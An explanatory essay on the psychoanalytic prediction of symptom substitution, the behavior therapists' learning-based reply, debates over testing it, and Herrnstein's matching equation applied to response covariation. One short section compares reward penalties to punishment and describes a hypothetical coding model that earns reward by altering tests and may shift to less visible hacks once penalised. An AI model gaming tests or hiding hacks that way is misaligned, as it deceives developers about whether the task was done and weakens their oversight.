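# Symptom substitution and response covariation: does a suppressed behavior return in another form?

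## The prediction that a removed symptom will be replaced

Symptom substitution is the appearance of a new symptom because treatment removed an earlier one but left its supposed cause in place. Psychodynamic therapists, such as psychoanalysts, trace psychological trouble to unconscious conflict. They long expected symptom substitution to follow any treatment aimed only at the symptom. Behavior therapists, who from the 1950s treated patients with methods drawn from laboratory research on learning, rejected the idea. Some later turned it into a broader question, response covariation: when one behavior changes, which others change with it, and in which direction?

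The two schools clashed over bed-wetting, among other problems. If a seven-year-old wets the bed most nights and has no disease of the bladder or nerves, the parents can put an alarm pad in the bed. Time's *Medicine* column described an early model, invented by the psychologist John Morgan at Northwestern University, with wires of opposite charge on either side of a cloth. When the cloth gets damp, it completes a weak circuit that rings a bell and wakes the child. The psychologists O. H. Mowrer and W. M. Mowrer popularized the method in 1938. Bollard (1982), who treated bed-wetters at a children's hospital in Adelaide, reported that published studies usually found success rates of 75 to 90 percent after about two months, but that about 40 percent of those successfully treated wet the bed again within two years.

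If this child were dry after two months, an analyst of the period would have expected a new symptom to replace the bed-wetting. Bollard quotes O. H. Mowrer's 1950 summary of the common analytic explanations, in which bed-wetting was a substitute gratification of repressed sexuality, a sign of deep anxiety, or a disguised attack on parents whom the child did not dare to attack openly. The alarm does not treat any of these supposed causes. De Curtins, whom Bollard also cites, warned in 1957 that the replacement might be worse than a wet bed, and gave severe neurosis and fire-setting as examples.

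A behavior therapist would have expected treatment to stop the bedwetting and probably make the child happier. The psychologist S. H. Lovibond argued in 1964 that the psychoanalysts had reversed cause and effect. Years of wetting the bed, and of other people's reactions to it, could disturb a child who had been well to begin with, so stopping the wetting should help.

If the child starts wetting again, that is a relapse, the return of the same symptom. It doesn't favor either side, because an analyst can attribute it to the unresolved conflict and a behavior therapist to training that wore off. Substitution would require a different symptom that appeared because the wetting stopped.

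### Freud's model of a symptom

The analyst's expectation comes from a theory that Sigmund Freud developed in Vienna from the 1890s onward. The theory starts with a wish, nearly always a sexual one in his account, that a person cannot satisfy in real life and finds unacceptable. Freud held that if the person consciously considers the wish and rejects it, it loses its energy and survives as a harmless memory. The person may instead repress the wish, which means shutting it out of consciousness without being aware of doing so. The person then does not remember the wish, but it keeps its energy.

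Freud explained repression by picturing the mind as two rooms. Impulses crowd a large anteroom, which represents the unconscious, and a doorkeeper decides which may enter the small reception room where consciousness resides. Freud admitted that this picture was crude and even incorrect, but he kept it because it was useful.

Freud thought that when libido, his term for the energy of the sexual instincts, is denied ordinary satisfaction, it returns to forms of satisfaction that the person knew in childhood and never entirely gave up. If the ego (roughly, the part of the mind that deals with reality and controls action) does not object, the person gets an unusual but real satisfaction and does not fall ill. If the ego objects, a symptom forms as a compromise that satisfies the wish a little, in disguise, and also expresses the prohibition. One of Freud's patients had left her impotent husband,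 whom she loved. Freud read her obsessional ritual as a repeated denial of her husband's impotence, which gave her a satisfaction she could not have in the marriage. He thought symptoms were so persistent because both the wish and the prohibition sustained them.

The prediction rests on the idea that a symptom gives a repressed impulse a partial outlet. If a hypnotist forbids the symptom or an alarm interrupts it, the impulse keeps its energy and remains repressed, so it should find another outlet. Freud told his students that the only tangible part of the illness left after the symptoms disappear is the ability to form new ones. He proposed to cure the illness by making the patient conscious of the impulse. The patient could then decide the conflict knowingly, and the conditions for forming symptoms would no longer exist.

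The argument holds only if a repressed impulse keeps its energy for years and needs discharge rather than simply fading. Freud's wording is also weaker than the prediction people later drew from it, because a person can have the ability to form new symptoms and never use it. He gave no rule for when the next symptom should appear or what it should look like, and this gap later contributed to a published exchange over whether anyone could test the prediction. He also restricted his account to three conditions, which do not include bed-wetting: phobias of the kind he called anxiety hysteria, conversion hysteria (bodily symptoms with a psychological origin) and obsessional neurosis.

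### What Freud wrote about removing symptoms

For years Freud tried to remove symptoms directly by hypnotic suggestion, in which the physician hypnotizes the patient and tells the symptom to go. He explained why he had stopped in *On Psychotherapy* (1905), a lecture he gave to Viennese physicians in December 1904. In all grave cases the suggestions had stopped working, and then "the disease, or one replacing it, reappeared." Borrowing a comparison from Leonardo da Vinci, he likened suggestion to painting, which adds material, and analysis to sculpture, which takes it away. Suggestion puts a prohibition on top of the illness, while analysis removes the idea that is making the patient ill. In 1917 he similarly told his students that, some time after hypnosis, he would learn that the old complaint was back or that the patient had a different one.

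Freud's report that symptoms removed by hypnosis came back or were replaced is the nearest thing to a founding observation for symptom substitution, but it is weak evidence. He gave no numbers and mentioned relapse and replacement together, so we can't tell how often he saw the replacement that the theory requires. In 1917 he also conceded that suggestion sometimes produced a complete and lasting cure, for reasons he never discovered. The case he described at most length was a relapse, in which a woman's severe condition vanished under hypnosis, came back unchanged when she took a dislike to him, vanished after they reconciled, and came back when she turned hostile again. Freud concluded that hypnotic cures depend on the patient's feelings toward the physician. That would explain the failures without assuming that blocked energy is rerouted.

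Freud did not say in these passages that removing a symptom was dangerous. In the 1904 lecture he said that any method that achieves the aim of treatment is good, and he advised against psychoanalysis when a threatening symptom must be removed quickly. His example was hysterical anorexia, a patient's refusal to eat.

His position in 1895 is further still from the later warnings. He was then using the cathartic method of his colleague Josef Breuer, in which the patient recalls the event behind a symptom and gives vent to the emotion attached to it. Freud admitted that the method did not reach the underlying causes of hysteria and so could not stop fresh symptoms from replacing the old. During an acute attack, he wrote, the physician should expect prompt replacements. But he defended the method anyway. If the acute illness was over and only leftover symptoms remained, it could remove them for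 good. In chronic cases he thought each existing symptom was a weak spot at which new ones formed more easily, so that clearing symptoms away made the patient *more* resistant. (He meant clearing them by catharsis, which he believed also undid the psychological changes beneath them. He might not have extended the point to a bell and a damp cloth.)

Later analysts extended what Freud had reported about hypnotic suggestion in severe neuroses to direct treatment in general, including the treatment of childhood habits, and came to see the replacement symptom as dangerous. In *Principles of Behavior Modification*, Bandura (1969) described the prevailing belief that direct treatment was worse than useless, because the untouched disorder would produce a new and possibly more disabling symptom. He cited one author, Bookbinder, for the claim that the substitute might threaten the patient's life. Bandura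 was a leading opponent of psychodynamic theory and had no reason to present it favorably, but De Curtins's remark about fire-setting suggests that he did not invent the doctrine.

Not everyone on the psychodynamic side held the strong version of this prediction. The paper *Behavior therapy as a test of psychoanalytic theory* proposed that new symptoms are likely only in the small minority of patients who cannot learn better psychological defenses during or after treatment. This claim is more believable but also harder to refute, because it is compatible with any number of patients staying well.

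### The symptom as learned behavior

Behavior therapists did not attribute symptoms to a hidden conflict. In *Behaviour Therapy and Behaviour Modification Background and Development* (2018), a lecture first published in 1980, Eelen explained that they assumed people acquire and maintain abnormal behavior through the same learning processes as normal behavior. To explain a symptom, the therapist looks at what comes before and after it.

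Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behavior before it more frequent. Bandura gives the example of a busy parent who ignores a child's mild requests. The child asks louder and finally screams, and the parent gives in to get some quiet. The parent's attention has reinforced the screaming, so the child will scream sooner next time. Nobody intended this, and the explanation doesn't refer to any conflict inside the child.

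Extinction means withholding the reinforcement that has maintained a behavior. Here the parent would stop responding to screams and, if well advised, start responding to ordinary requests. Punishment is a consequence that makes the behavior before it less frequent, but a parent who punishes screaming may leave its reinforcement in place. Bandura retells the case of Billy, an autistic boy whose father punished misbehavior at once. The punishment worked only while his father was at home, when Billy was a model child. Billy would stand at the window until his father's car had pulled out, and then tear up his mother's dresses and smash the furniture.

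Learning theorists explained fears somewhat differently, drawing on Ivan Pavlov's experiments on dogs. In classical conditioning, an event that repeatedly accompanies something frightening or painful comes to produce fear by itself. Psychoanalysts and learning theorists usually argued over the case of Freud's patient Little Hans, a five-year-old who was terrified of horses. Freud held that the boy's anxiety arose from rivalry with his father and fear of castration, and only later shifted to horses.

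The behavior therapists Joseph Wolpe and Stanley Rachman reinterpreted the case in 1960, and Bandura made the same argument using Freud's own notes. He counted at least four frightening incidents involving real or pretend horses. In the last, just before the phobia began, Hans saw a horse pulling a bus fall down and thought it was dead. His fear then matched the details of that accident. Large horses scared him more than small ones, and loaded carts more than empty ones. A full cart with one horse frightened him but one with two horses did not, which is hard to explain as a displaced fear of his father.

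If Freud was right, a therapist who cured Hans of his fear of horses would leave his fear of his father in place, and that fear could then attach to something else, whereas if Bandura was right, no fear would remain after the cure.

Behavior therapists often supported their view with an experiment that Ayllon, Haughton and Hughes published in 1965. Staff gave cigarettes to a hospitalized woman with schizophrenia when she carried a broom, until she carried it everywhere. A psychiatrist who did not know about the cigarettes suggested that the broom might be a child to her, a phallic symbol, or the sceptre of an all-powerful queen. She gave up the broom when the rewards stopped and had not taken it up again two years later.

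The story shows how easily a clinician can find a deep meaning in behavior that has a simple cause. But Eelen, himself a behavior therapist, pointed out that reinforcement can produce one strange behavior without having produced the others. Likewise, a treatment based on learning may work on a problem that began in some other way. For example, Mellon and McGrath (2000), in *Empirically Supported Treatments in Pediatric Psychology*, judged the bed-wetting alarm well supported by research but found little work on how it produces its effect. So a dry bed does not refute the analyst's explanation of why the child was wetting. The analyst's prediction can be tested only by checking afterward whether a new problem has appeared.

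Bandura also objected to how analysts framed the dispute, as one between treating causes and treating only symptoms. If the learning account is correct, a therapist who withdraws the reinforcement for a behavior is treating its cause. Both schools wanted to change whatever was keeping the problem going, but they disagreed about what that was.

### Why it mattered in the 1950s and 1960s

When behavior therapy appeared in the 1950s, psychoanalysis dominated psychotherapy. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck published figures suggesting that neurotic patients did as well without psychotherapy as with it, and he later argued that behavior therapy did have effects. The obvious reply for psychoanalysts was symptom substitution. If the prediction held, a therapist who cured a phobia in a few sessions had only replaced it with another symptom, possibly a worse one. This would look like a success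 in a study that measured only the phobia, so better results on the treated symptom could not settle the dispute.

The two sides also trusted different kinds of evidence. The psychiatric paper *Psychoanalysis and Behavior Therapy* traces psychoanalysis to clinicians trying to understand what patients reported about their inner lives, and behavior therapy to experimenters who deliberately excluded private experience. An analyst could therefore dismiss a count of symptoms as superficial, while a behavior therapist could dismiss an analyst's interpretation as guesswork.

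If the prediction was false, therapists who acted on it harmed their patients by withholding direct treatment. Tiebout (1958), a psychiatrist who treated alcoholics, recalls in *Direct Treatment of a Symptom* that he had fully accepted the view that all behavior was a symptom of something unconscious. After Freud, he wrote, direct treatment "lost all caste." Therapists put up with the drinking while they searched for its causes, and very few of their patients got better.

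Tiebout changed his mind when one of his patients recovered through Alcoholics Anonymous, which tried to stop people from drinking without addressing why they drank. The drug Antabuse, which makes people unable to tolerate alcohol, also supported treating the drinking directly. He observed that no surgeon leaves a cancer alone while investigating its origins. He still believed in unconscious motives and used them to understand why patients resisted giving up alcohol. This is one clinician's impression, and he was not checking for new symptoms, but it shows that a therapist could accept much of Freud and still reject the ban on treating symptoms directly.

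### The corresponding question about AI

Developers of AI models face a similar question, though it doesn't involve repressed wishes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. The score is called a proxy reward because it only approximates what the developers want. For example, a coding model might earn points when its program passes a set of tests, and it could earn the same points by altering the tests. Earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. A developer who detects a hack can subtract points for it, which is called a reward penalty. Like the punishment in Billy's case, the penalty applies only where someone is looking, so the model can still earn points through other hacks. The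 developer then needs to know whether the penalized hack will disappear, give way to another hack, or continue in a form that is harder to see.

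## Can the prediction be tested? The arguments of analysts and behavior therapists

Behavior therapists at first rejected the prediction. Bandura cites the psychologist Aubrey Yates's 1958 article, "Symptoms and Symptom Substitution," for the claim that symptom substitution does not exist. This claim fits the simplest version of the learning account, in which a symptom has no underlying cause that could produce another symptom.

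In 1962 Bookbinder warned that a substitute symptom could threaten the patient's life. Bandura suspected that people who issued such warnings wanted to discourage new treatments more than to protect patients. He also repeated Grossberg's 1964 argument that the "depth" psychotherapies did more harm by failing to relieve chronic and disabling problems. Neither remark shows whether substitutes occur, though Grossberg's is relevant to a patient deciding what to do. Someone who has already lost his job because of a fear of travel might reasonably accept some risk of a new symptom.

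The behavior therapist Arnold Lazarus took a more moderate position in 1965. In "Behavior Therapy, Incomplete Treatment, and Symptom Substitution" he attributed apparent cases of substitution to therapists who had treated only part of the problem. Suppose a man drinks before parties because strangers frighten him. If a therapist stops the drinking but ignores the fear, the man may stay at home or take tranquilizers instead. An analyst would agree that this treatment was incomplete, but would say it had missed an unconscious conflict that the behavior therapist can't treat, rather than a learned fear that he can treat next.

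Lazarus's explanation, however, fits any result, because the treatment can be called incomplete if a new symptom appears and complete if none does. Unless the therapist lists beforehand everything that a complete treatment has to cover, no patient can count as evidence against the claim that complete behavior therapy prevents substitution. Analysts did follow this exchange, and Wallace and Rothstein (1975) cited both Yates and Lazarus in a psychoanalytic journal, in *Symptom substitution in a male hysteric*.

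Some behavior therapists went further and used their results against psychoanalysis as a whole. According to the psychiatrist Doris Mayer, they contended that analytic theory "of whatever sort" was invalid because they had high success rates and had not seen other symptoms replace the ones they treated. The abstract of *Basic Principles and Practices of Behavior Therapy of Neuroses* makes a weaker claim, that studies had found very low rates of substitution. Testing that claim requires counting cases, whereas one well-documented case would refute the claim that substitution never happens. A very low rate is also compatible with the view in *Behavior therapy as a test of psychoanalytic theory* that new symptoms are likely only in a small minority of patients. Moderates in the two schools may therefore have disagreed more about why substitution happens than about how often.

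### Bandura's objection

Bandura thought the issue "hopelessly muddled" and argued that no one could ever satisfactorily test the hypothesis, because its supporters had not specified what counts as a symptom, what form a substitute will take, when it should appear, or under what social conditions it is most likely to appear.

He doubted that anyone could supply an agreed list of symptoms, because people call a behavior a symptom when they disapprove of it, and they disapprove of different things. A boy's parents may see his aggression as healthy and masculine, while his school sees it as a sign of a disorder. A civilian who commits a brutal killing gets a psychiatric diagnosis, and so does a recruit who cannot kill in battle. When delinquents beat a stranger and take his wallet, people consider them thieves, but if they leave the wallet, people assume they are disturbed, even when they beat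 him to impress their friends. The same disagreement would affect any count of substitute symptoms. If a timid woman loses her phobia and starts arguing with her husband, he may consider the arguing a new symptom, while her therapist considers it a sign of confidence.

The timing is just as unclear, since Freud set no general limit on how long a substitute symptom could take to appear. In a 1982 review, the psychologist Alan Kazdin asked when researchers could stop following patients and be confident that no substitute was still to come. Psyciencia's *¿Qué sucede cuando un síntoma deja de estar presente*, a Spanish-language article on the debate, points out that one could hardly blame a therapy for a symptom that appeared forty years later. Most people would agree, but the theory gives no reason to choose any particular cutoff.

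Bandura wrote that investigators trying to prove that substitution does not occur would need an exhaustive list of symptoms and would have to examine every client thoroughly and repeatedly for an indefinite period. Even this would be "all for naught," because they could not tell whether a new problem was a product of the original conflict, a fresh reaction to some pressure in the person's life, or an old problem that went unnoticed while a worse one was present. Psyciencia gives the example of a patient whose panic attacks stop after behavior therapy. A year later someone close to the patient dies, and grief turns into depression. Or it becomes obvious, once the attacks stop, that the patient and his partner are not getting along. An analyst could describe the depression or the quarrels as a substitute for the panic, and the facts of this one case would not show whether the analyst was right.

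### A badly stated hypothesis is not a false one

Bandura's objection shows that nobody had stated the hypothesis precisely enough to test it, but it does not refute the hypothesis. Researchers can fill most of the gaps by choosing which problems to look for, when to look and in what setting. If they find nothing, a defender of the hypothesis may reply that the substitute took another form or appeared later, but must then say which form and when, so that the next study can check. Each study, however, tests only one version of the hypothesis.

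It is harder to tell a substitute from a coincidence. Bandura may well be right that no reliable criterion exists for doing so in an individual client, but a comparison of groups doesn't require one. If patients are assigned to direct treatment at random, other causes of new problems, such as deaths in the family and failing marriages, should be about equally common in both groups. If the directly treated patients then develop more new problems than the others, by a margin too large for chance, the treatment is responsible for the excess, even though nobody can identify the patients in whom a substitute appeared.

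Peterson, McGuire and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Examination of Symptom Substitution Associated with Behavior Therapy*, took this approach with 228 people who had Tourette's disorder or another lasting tic disorder. Tics are sudden movements or sounds that come and go without treatment. The data came from two trials that randomly assigned patients to behavior therapy or supportive counseling. At the start, evaluators went through a checklist of 40 common tics with each patient. A tic that later bothered the patient counted as new only if the patient had not reported it on an earlier checklist. Otherwise the researchers assumed that an old tic had become more bothersome. This rule addresses Bandura's worry about old problems that are noticed late.

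The researchers also compared adverse events, changes in tic medication and, in the children, the course of other psychiatric symptoms. They had thus specified what to count, over what period, and against which comparison group. The comparison was essential because more than half the patients in each group developed a new tic within ten weeks, and a clinician who had seen only the behavior therapy patients might easily have taken the new tics for substitution.

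The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum thought the prediction could be tested. In a 1984 book that Psyciencia quotes, he called it "risky" in the sense of Karl Popper, who held that a theory earns credit by making predictions that could easily fail. Grünbaum considered it risky because rival theories, such as those of the behavior therapists, did not make the same prediction. That was true of Yates's theory but not of Bandura's. Bandura expected one undesirable behavior to replace another whenever a therapist suppressed a behavior without removing whatever had maintained it. A new symptom after behavior therapy would therefore count against Yates without favoring Freud over Bandura.

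Bandura's objection also applies to his fellow behavior therapists. If nobody can recognize a substitute, nobody can report that none appeared, so a behavior therapist cannot claim both that the hypothesis is untestable and that his results have disproved it. Bandura mostly avoided this contradiction. He called Yates's denial partisan and said that nobody could prove the absence of substitutes. The therapists whose views Mayer reported had a weaker argument, because they treated their own experience as a refutation, although a therapist who follows up a phobia patient mainly wants to know about the phobia.

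Even a careful search that finds no new symptoms can't show that they never occur. If researchers follow *n* patients and none develops a new symptom, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 3/*n*. That limit is about 3 percent with 100 patients and about 1 percent with 300. Small studies can therefore contradict the old belief that direct treatment generally produces a new symptom, but they can't rule out new symptoms in the small minority of patients that some psychodynamic writers had in mind.

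### Tryon's verdict and his proposed experiment

By the 1980s the argument had mostly died down. Tryon (2008), in *Whatever happened to symptom substitution?*, concluded that psychologists had abandoned the question without answering it, partly because substitution did not seem to occur and partly because the methodological problems looked too serious. Meanwhile, teachers kept teaching the psychodynamic model that implies substitution, and clinicians kept using that model.

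Tryon did not think that the thousands of successful behavior therapy studies could settle whether symptom substitution occurs. In a passage that Psyciencia quotes, he remarks that not looking for a phenomenon is a good way not to find it. The follow-up in a phobia trial, for example, is unlikely to include questions about eating or sleep, where a substitute symptom could appear. He considered the few studies that had tested for substitution patchy and out of date.

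Tryon thought the prediction was testable and proposed an experiment. The Mind Hacks blog post *Whatever happened to symptom substitution?*, named after his paper, quotes the plan. Researchers find patients who share a problem that might be a symptom in the psychoanalytic sense and divide them into two demographically matched groups. One group receives psychoanalytic treatment, and the other receives treatment directed only at the symptom. If the first group gets better and the second develops substitutes, the problem is a genuine psychoanalytic symptom. The researchers then offer psychoanalytic therapy to the patients with substitutes, which Tryon considered an ethical duty. If these patients recovered, that would be further evidence.

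If substitutes appeared, as an analyst would hope, the result would be impressive. It would be more so with random assignment, since matching two groups on age and sex does not make them alike in other respects. But Tryon defines genuine psychoanalytic symptoms as the ones that patients replace. If no substitutes appeared, the researchers would therefore conclude that this problem is not a genuine symptom, and the hypothesis would survive because it concerns only genuine symptoms. An analyst could accept the same result for phobias, bed-wetting and compulsions and still believe that removing a genuine symptom produces a substitute. Tryon offered the design as a way to certify symptoms, and it may serve that purpose, but it cannot show that the hypothesis is false.

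Behavior therapists can also use the definition to dismiss counterexamples. Psyciencia describes a published case in which a four-year-old boy began wetting the bed while a behavioral program was reducing his thumb-sucking. Tryon refused to count this as substitution because nobody had demonstrated that thumb-sucking was a symptom of an underlying disorder. He suggested that a badly timed treatment had put the boy under stress. He may be right about the stress, and a single case proves little. But by Tryon's own definition, the appearance of a substitute is half of what demonstrates that a problem is a symptom, so if a case counts only when the problem has already been shown to be a symptom, no first case can ever be counted.

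Analysts could make the prediction testable by recording it before treatment begins. They would interview each patient, record whether they believe an unconscious conflict sustains the problem, and perhaps name the substitute symptom they expect. *Behavior therapy as a test of psychoanalytic theory* suggests that psychoanalytic theory may help predict what form a new symptom takes. Researchers would then randomly assign the patients to direct treatment or other care. Suppose the patients judged to have such a conflict developed no more new problems after direct treatment than after other care. An analyst could still maintain that some symptoms are sustained by unconscious conflict and that his colleagues had failed to identify them. But he could no longer advise a patient against direct treatment, because he would have no way of telling which patients were at risk.

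*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy or Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (2014) comes close to this experiment. Researchers in Denmark randomly assigned 70 patients with bulimia nervosa, a disorder of binge eating and purging, to either two years of weekly psychoanalytic therapy or 20 sessions of cognitive-behavioral therapy over five months. Cognitive-behavioral therapy developed from behavior therapy and also works on the patient's beliefs. The psychoanalytic treatment assumed that bulimic symptoms ward off feelings and desires, so its designers had accepted in advance that bulimia was the kind of symptom to which the prediction applies. The researchers also measured depression, anxiety and interpersonal problems five times over the two years, which might well have revealed a substitute symptom.

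The trial's results are also open to interpretation. The psychoanalytic patients improved in several ways, but only 15 percent had stopped bingeing and purging after two years, so it is unclear whether they "got better" as Tryon's definition requires. The researchers concluded that the psychoanalytic treatment needed a more structured, symptom-focused version. That revision makes clinical sense, but it does not change the theory of the symptom.

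Peterson and colleagues concede that their tic study was arguably not a true test, because its comparison group received supportive counseling instead of psychoanalysis. They may be conceding too much. Analysts predict both that direct treatment produces new symptoms and that analysis prevents them, and only the second prediction requires a psychoanalytic group. To test the first, researchers can use any comparison group whose members have the same problem and receive no direct treatment for it. Analysts would have a better objection to the tic study if they argued that tics may come from the nervous system and not from a conflict, but they would need to say so before seeing the results.

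### Observations that both sides should accept

Because Bandura also expected new symptoms after some kinds of treatment, a fair test has to vary what the therapist does about the reinforcement. The table shows what each theory predicts for patients who have lost the original symptom.

| What the therapist does | If an unconscious conflict sustains the symptom | If reinforcement sustains it |
|---|---|---|
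| Suppresses the behavior but leaves its reinforcement available | New symptoms | New behavior that earns the same reinforcement |
| Withdraws the reinforcement and teaches an acceptable alternative | New symptoms | No more new problems than in a comparison group |
| Resolves the conflict through analysis | No more new problems than in a comparison group | Depends on whether the reinforcement also changed |

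The second row separates the theories best. If these patients stayed as healthy as the comparison group over the agreed period, an analyst who had identified the symptoms beforehand should count that against his theory. If they developed more new problems, a behavior therapist who had declared the treatment complete beforehand should count that against his own theory, and he could not use Lazarus's explanation.

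If new problems did appear, the researchers could extend Tryon's last step. They would again randomly assign the affected patients to two groups. One group would receive psychoanalytic therapy. For the other, the researchers would look for whatever reinforces the new behavior and withdraw it. An analyst would expect the second group to keep developing new symptoms until someone resolved the conflict. A behavior therapist would expect the new behavior to stop once it was no longer reinforced, provided that the patient had a better way to get the same result.

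## The behavioral explanation of why one response replaces another

Bandura quotes a case from Levy's 1943 study of overdependent children, in which a ten-year-old boy got his way at home by screaming. When screaming stopped working, he began nagging instead. A behavior therapist would say that the boy still wanted things from his mother and knew more than one way of getting them, whereas an analyst could say that nagging was a new outlet for his inner trouble.

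Bandura built his general explanation on that second idea. People learn various ways of coping with stresses and demands, and in any situation these form a hierarchy, ordered by how likely each is to bring a good result. When his mother refused him something, the boy's hierarchy may have run from screaming to nagging to asking politely. If the top response stops working, he moves down the list. What replaces it therefore depends on which responses are lower on the list, how strong they are, and how many situations the top response served. A man who drinks both when he is lonely and when he is angry may, after he quits, telephone a friend when he is lonely and start a fight when he is angry.

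Heinicke (2011), in *The Effects of Fixed-Time Reinforcement Schedules on Functional Response Classes*, points out that observers may never have seen some of the lower responses before then, because the top response worked so well that the person never needed another. The boy's mother might honestly report that his nagging was new, even though he had learned long before that it worked on his grandmother.

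Heinicke also describes a simple model of a hierarchy that Shabani, Carr and Petursdottir built in 2009 with three buttons. Each button was farther from the child than the last and harder to press. When pressing any of them earned snacks or tokens, three of the four children mostly pressed the easiest. When pressing the easiest no longer earned rewards, most of the pressing moved to the middle button, and it moved back when the rewards resumed. Effort alone seems to have determined the order here. Outside the laboratory, habit and the size of the reward would matter too.

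### When Bandura expected replacement

Bandura held that a therapist can't remove a behavior directly, short of damaging the nervous system, but can only change the conditions that produce it. If a boy disrupts lessons because the work is too hard for him, and treatment doesn't make it easier, he may keep disrupting them in the same way or find another. Bandura thought such treatments would produce small, unpredictable or short-lived changes that could easily be mistaken for symptom substitution.

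Extinction does change the conditions, because the behavior is no longer rewarded. Bandura expected the person to fall back on other behavior that had been of some use before. If that behavior is acceptable and other people reward it, the problem is solved. If most of what the person knows how to do is unsatisfactory, the therapist has to extinguish one bad response after another. The same procedure can thus work well for one child and badly for another, depending on what each had already learned.

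Punishment adds a threat but does not remove the reward. A teenager who steals for money and for his friends' admiration still wants both after a severe punishment. Bandura expected that if the teenager knew few lawful ways to get them, he would turn to other offenses that were "more successful in avoiding detection and subsequent punishments." Bandura also expected the original offense to return wherever the risk of being caught was low or the threat was weaker.

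Bandura's argument for this is sound but limited, because he reasoned from principle and gave no figures. People are punished only for acts that somebody notices. Rewarded acts that go unnoticed keep their full value, so a punished person has most reason to repeat those, and they are also the least likely to be recorded. A fall in recorded offenses could therefore mean that the teenager has reformed or that he has become more careful.

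Behavior driven by fear is different because its reward is relief. Someone afraid of contamination feels better after washing her hands. If a therapist stops her from washing but does nothing about the fear, anything else that brings relief, such as wearing gloves all day, will become a habit. As evidence, Bandura cited an experiment by Neal Miller in which rats learned a new way out of a frightening compartment after the old one stopped working. Reducing the woman's fear would remove the reward for both washing and wearing gloves.

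Bandura thought therapists could "easily" prevent another problem behavior from replacing the first if, from the beginning, they removed the reinforcement for the first and encouraged a better alternative. That seems optimistic, because the therapist has to know what the reinforcement is and be able to control it. If a teenager's friends admire him for the behavior, for example, the therapist can't make them stop.

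### From symptom substitution to response covariation

Bandura also remarked that a well-designed treatment may bring improvements in areas it did not target. Kazdin's 1982 review allowed for such improvements by treating substitution as one possible outcome of response covariation. When a treated behavior changes, an untreated one may get worse, as the psychoanalysts predicted, or it may improve. It may also stay the same, in which case the two behaviors do not covary.

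In the same year, Lindsay and Stoffelmayr (1982) reached a similar position in *The Concept of Generalization in Behaviour Therapy*, but they started instead from improvements in untreated behaviors. Therapists attributed these to "response generalization," which Lindsay and Stoffelmayr considered a weak explanation. They found it more useful to suppose that behaviors are functionally related, so that changing one changes another. They also allowed that covert responses, such as a patient's thoughts, might account for the change.

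Tics provide an example of the favorable direction. Peterson and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which Woods and colleagues treated only the vocal tics of five children who also had motor tics. The vocal tics fell by 83 percent and the untreated motor tics by 26 percent. The drop in motor tics may be partly due to chance, since the study included only five children and tics come and go on their own, but someone expecting substitution would have predicted an increase.

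Under Kazdin's framing, researchers have to measure both improvement and worsening in untreated behavior. A study that counts only new problems can't detect improvement, and an average can hide changes in both directions. If the untreated behavior gets worse in half the patients and improves by the same amount in the other half, the average change is zero.

Behavior therapists predict which behaviors will change together using the idea of a response class, a set of behaviors that may look different but are maintained by the same consequence. In Heinicke's example, a pupil can get the teacher's attention by raising his hand, answering a question correctly, kicking a classmate or injuring himself. If the teacher begins to ignore the kicking but still rushes over when he hurts himself, the self-injury may increase. A therapist may therefore do better to treat the whole response class at once,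 as Sprague and Horner found with two adolescents in 1992.

How a behavior looks doesn't reliably show which response class it belongs to. One child may rock back and forth because it feels pleasant and another because adults react to it. Heinicke raises this problem with a 2004 study of repetitive movements by Rapp and colleagues. When the researchers prevented each participant's most frequent movement, other movements decreased in some participants and increased in others. But the researchers had not tested whether the same consequence maintained all of a participant's movements, so we can't tell whether these changes occurred within one response class or between several.

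### Herrnstein's equation

Therapists can use response classes to identify which behaviors may replace each other, but not to estimate by how much. For that, they can use an equation from the psychologist R. J. Herrnstein. His *Sobre a lei do efeito* (2008), the Portuguese translation of a 1970 paper, describes an experiment in which pigeons could peck either of two disks for food. The food became available at irregular intervals, at most 40 times an hour in all, and Herrnstein varied how much of it came from each disk. The birds divided their pecks in nearly the same proportion as the food, so a bird that got three quarters of its food from the left disk made about three quarters of its pecks there. This held only if food was unavailable for a second and a half after each switch between disks. Without that delay, the birds tended to peck the two disks about equally, regardless of how much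 food came from each.

*Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* sets out the two assumptions that lead from this result to the equation. One is that behavior always divides in proportion to reinforcement, as it did with the pigeons. The other is that everything the animal does, including grooming and looking around, adds up to a constant total, *k*. Any one response then makes up the same share of *k* as its reinforcement makes up of all reinforcement:

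rate of a response = *k* × its own reinforcement ÷ (reinforcement for all measured responses + background reinforcement)

Background reinforcement is whatever reinforcement the person gets from other sources, such as television, friends or scratching an itch. In *The Importance of Herrnstein's Mathematical Statement of the Law of Effect*, McDowell (1982) drew two lessons for therapists from the equation. First, a given reward supports a lot of behavior in a barren environment and much less in a rich one. Second, a behavior can become more or less frequent even if its own consequences stay the same, because its frequency depends on its share of the total reinforcement.

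McDowell used the second point to explain a result that Sajwaj, Twardosz and Burke had reported in 1972. When a boy's teacher stopped responding to his conversation, he began talking more to his classmates. They presumably responded to him as before, but their responses now made up a larger share of the reinforcement he received. McDowell thought such changes should not really be called side effects, since they may follow directly from what the therapist did.

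### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boy gets his mother's attention by screaming (A), nagging (B) and hitting his sister (C). He makes 100 responses of all kinds in an hour, so *k* is 100. In that hour screaming earns him 60 units of attention, nagging 30 and hitting 10. A single scream can earn more than one unit. Everything else he does earns 100 units of background reinforcement. Total reinforcement is then 200, so he screams 100 × 60 ÷ 200 = 30 times an hour. By the same calculation, he nags 15 times and hits his sister 5 times.

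| What the mother does | Screaming (A) | Nagging (B) | Hitting (C) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds as she always has | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Ignores screaming | 0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 28.6 |
| Ignores screaming and gives that attention to nagging | 0 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Ignores screaming and gives 100 units for polite requests | 0 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| Ignores all three and gives 100 units for polite requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

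If she ignores the screaming and changes nothing else, total reinforcement drops to 140. Nagging and hitting both increase by 43 percent, although each is reinforced as much as before. A therapist who recorded only the hitting would correctly report a harmful side effect, and one who recorded all three behaviors would correctly report that problem behavior had fallen by almost half. The parents might still reject the treatment, because a blow is worse than a nag and the equation counts each as one response.

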